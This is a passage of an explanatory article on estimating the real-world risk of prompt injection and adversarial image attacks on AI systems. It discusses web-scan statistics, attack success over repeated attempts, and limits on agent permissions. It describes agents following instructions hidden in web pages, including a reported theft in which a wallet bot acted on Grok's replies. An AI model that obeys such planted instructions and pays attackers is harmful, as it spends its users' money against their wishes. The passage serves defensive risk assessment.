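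Web scans give a rough idea of how common the attempts are. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The most common instruction told AI systems to return random numbers, and many of the instructions came from site owners who wanted to keep bots away. In 5,200 tests, models followed such instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, perhaps because the model could tell a hidden comment from the main text. Google's scan found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote a business, though malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

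Both scans searched for known phrases in text, so they would have missed instructions inside images and altered pixels or sound. An attack that looks like an ordinary mistake may also never be recorded in an incident database. The lack of recorded perturbation attacks is therefore reasonable evidence that they aren't yet a common way to make money, but only weak evidence that nobody uses them.

### Six questions about a system

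An assessor can get from an attack result to a rough estimate of risk by asking the following questions about the whole system:

1. Who controls the input? Someone who uploads a file can set every pixel. Someone who puts up a sign has to work through a camera, and an honest user may pass on a file that a stranger has altered.
2. Which components are public? If the encoder is, the attacker can prepare everything in private, and the company sees only the finished image.
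3. What does the attacker gain, and could they get it more cheaply in another way?
4. How many attempts are possible, and does the attacker learn whether each one worked?
5. What may the model do? It might write a caption, approve a post or make a payment.
6. Who would notice a failure, and would they notice in time to undo it?

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, give a good reason to look beyond the model. With full access to systems that had millions of users, they found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, so improving each model wouldn't have fixed them.

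Official guidance covers part of this list. NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), gives assessors a common vocabulary for attacks. In a presentation, Vassilev sorts attackers by what they know and what they can control, such as the training data, the model, the source code or only the queries. That helps with the first two questions and part of the fourth. According to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, the taxonomy also touches on attacks that combine images, text and audio. But the categories only help assessors identify which attacks to test for. The product determines how often anyone will try an attack and what it would cost.

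System cards, the reports developers publish about the safety of new models, can supply test results for a risk estimate if they state the threat model, the number of attempts and whether the attackers adapted to the defences. A low success rate for typed prompt injections is not evidence that attacks through altered images or sound also rarely succeed.

### What a success rate means over many attempts

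Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If the company blocks an account after five failures, the attacker has only a 4.9% chance of success per account, and 300 attempts require 60 accounts. This can make an attack unprofitable even though the model is no more robust. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system, and they recommend lockouts for that reason. A lockout protects much less against an attacker who needs only one upload.

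Attempts often aren't independent. At the other extreme, the 1% could mean that the attack always works on one version of the model in 100 and never on the others. An attacker facing a single version would then have a 1% chance of success, however many times they tried. Real cases lie between 1% and 95%, so testers should measure success over repeated attempts as well as single ones.

Passing a test isn't very reassuring when the test is small. If the true failure rate were 3%, all 100 of 100 random trials would still pass with a probability of

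$$0.97^{100} \approx 4.8\%$$

A test of 100 trials with no successful attacks can't rule out a success rate near 3% with the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 300 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, again with no successes.

Even 30,000 random trials would be weak evidence about how a deliberate search would fare. The programmer Simon Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because the attacker's task is to find the remaining 1%. He is right when one success is enough, as when an agent leaks a password, but his view is too harsh for spam filters, since stopping 99% of spam still removes most of the harm.

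The average failure rate can also hide the most serious weakness. For example, one system might have 100 unrelated failures in 10,000 ordinary uses. If each failure costs 20 dollars, the loss is 2,000 dollars. A second system might handle all 10,000 uses correctly but fail whenever one universal perturbation is added to the input. Its average failure rate is lower, but an attacker who adds that perturbation to 10,000 inputs causes a loss of 200,000 dollars.

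A second check would help the first system much more than the second. If the check also misses 1% of cases, independently of the first system's failures, only about one of the 100 failures gets through. If the second system's check uses the same encoder, the universal perturbation may fool both the system and the check. But once the company has found a universal perturbation, it can search every upload for it, at least until the attacker computes another.

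### A captioning tool, a moderation filter and an agent

Suppose three products use the same public image encoder.

| | Photo captioning | Image moderation | Web agent with a wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the input | Usually the user | The person posting | Anyone with a web page |
| What an attacker gains | Very little | An audience, or sales from a scam | Money |
| Attempts | Many, with little point | As many as accounts allow | One per visit by any agent |
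| What the model may do | Write a caption | Approve or reject | Buy and pay |
| Who would notice | A user who can see the photo | Viewers, after publication | The account holder, perhaps much later |

People who caption their own photographs have no reason to fool the tool. If ten in every million photographs were attacks, then by Malik and colleagues' figures the robust encoder would protect two or three captions and spoil about 26,000 others. Those figures are for answers to questions, but captions also got slightly worse. The developer should spend the money on ordinary accuracy instead. The assessment would change if the tool described strangers' pictures to blind users, who might not notice a false caption, or if another program acted on the captions.

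Attackers want the moderation filter to fail, and they control every pixel of the pictures they upload. GPT-5.5 recognised only 9.1% of Nie and colleagues' altered unsafe pictures, so such a filter shouldn't be used alone. If missing such a picture is 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, a robust encoder could be worth using once one upload in 1,000 is an attack. Platforms can also add other defences. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers block attacks at scale. The verdict doesn't come instantly, so attackers can't easily tell which change helped.

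Averages can understate the danger to the agent because attackers try to draw visitors to their pages. If the agent visited 300 random pages a month, and one page in 124,000 contained an injected instruction, it would meet one about every 34 years. But the fake programming library's website was full of search terms that would bring in people with a particular coding problem.

Suppose 10,000 agents visit such a page and between 0.2% and 8% of them comply, the range that Khodayari and colleagues measured with mostly harmless instructions. At 3 dollars a payment, the attacker earns between 60 and 2,400 dollars. If each agent could spend 500 dollars without asking, the attacker could take between 10,000 and 400,000 dollars. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases, so the difference in losses comes entirely from the agents' permissions. Similarly, a researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's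 *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls an AI that can only summarise pages low-risk.

### Limits outside the model

The simplest measure is to give the model fewer powers. An agent that compares prices doesn't need to make payments, and one that buys groceries doesn't need to pay unknown recipients. The software that carries out payments should enforce these limits, because an attacker can try to override instructions in the model's prompt.

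A cap on each payment isn't enough. Zscaler's head of security research told SC Media that the attackers may have asked for only 1 to 5 dollars to stay within agents' usual spending limits. A cap on the daily total and required approval for new recipients would stop many small thefts from adding up.

Asking the user to confirm a purchase helps if the user sees accurate information. If an altered picture has fooled the model, the model's summary of what it is about to buy will be wrong too. The confirmation should therefore show the original picture, along with the recipient and amount from the payment system. Confirmations should also be rare, since someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them.

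Developers can also separate reading from acting. For example, one model reads a web page and is allowed to return only a price and a product number. A second model, which never receives the page, decides whether to buy. An attacker could still falsify the price but couldn't easily pass on an instruction to send money elsewhere.

Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's outputs against reliable labels. If people check 3,000 random uploads to the moderation filter and find no successful attack, the rate of successful attacks is probably below 0.1%. The break-even calculation can then use a measured rate instead of a guess. Sampling doesn't protect against a single very damaging attack, which it would almost certainly miss. Raff and colleagues also suggest retraining the model regularly, so that attacks already developed stop working. That will probably do little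 if the developer retrains the language model but keeps the same public encoder.

After the theft through Grok, Bankr stopped its bot from carrying out commands in Grok's replies. It also advised people who run such wallets to accept requests only from approved internet addresses and to turn off commands sent through replies on X. None of these measures required a more robust model. But according to The Insider, Bankr had blocked Grok's replies once before, and its developers had failed to carry the block over to the latest version of the bot. Companies have to test such restrictions again with every release.
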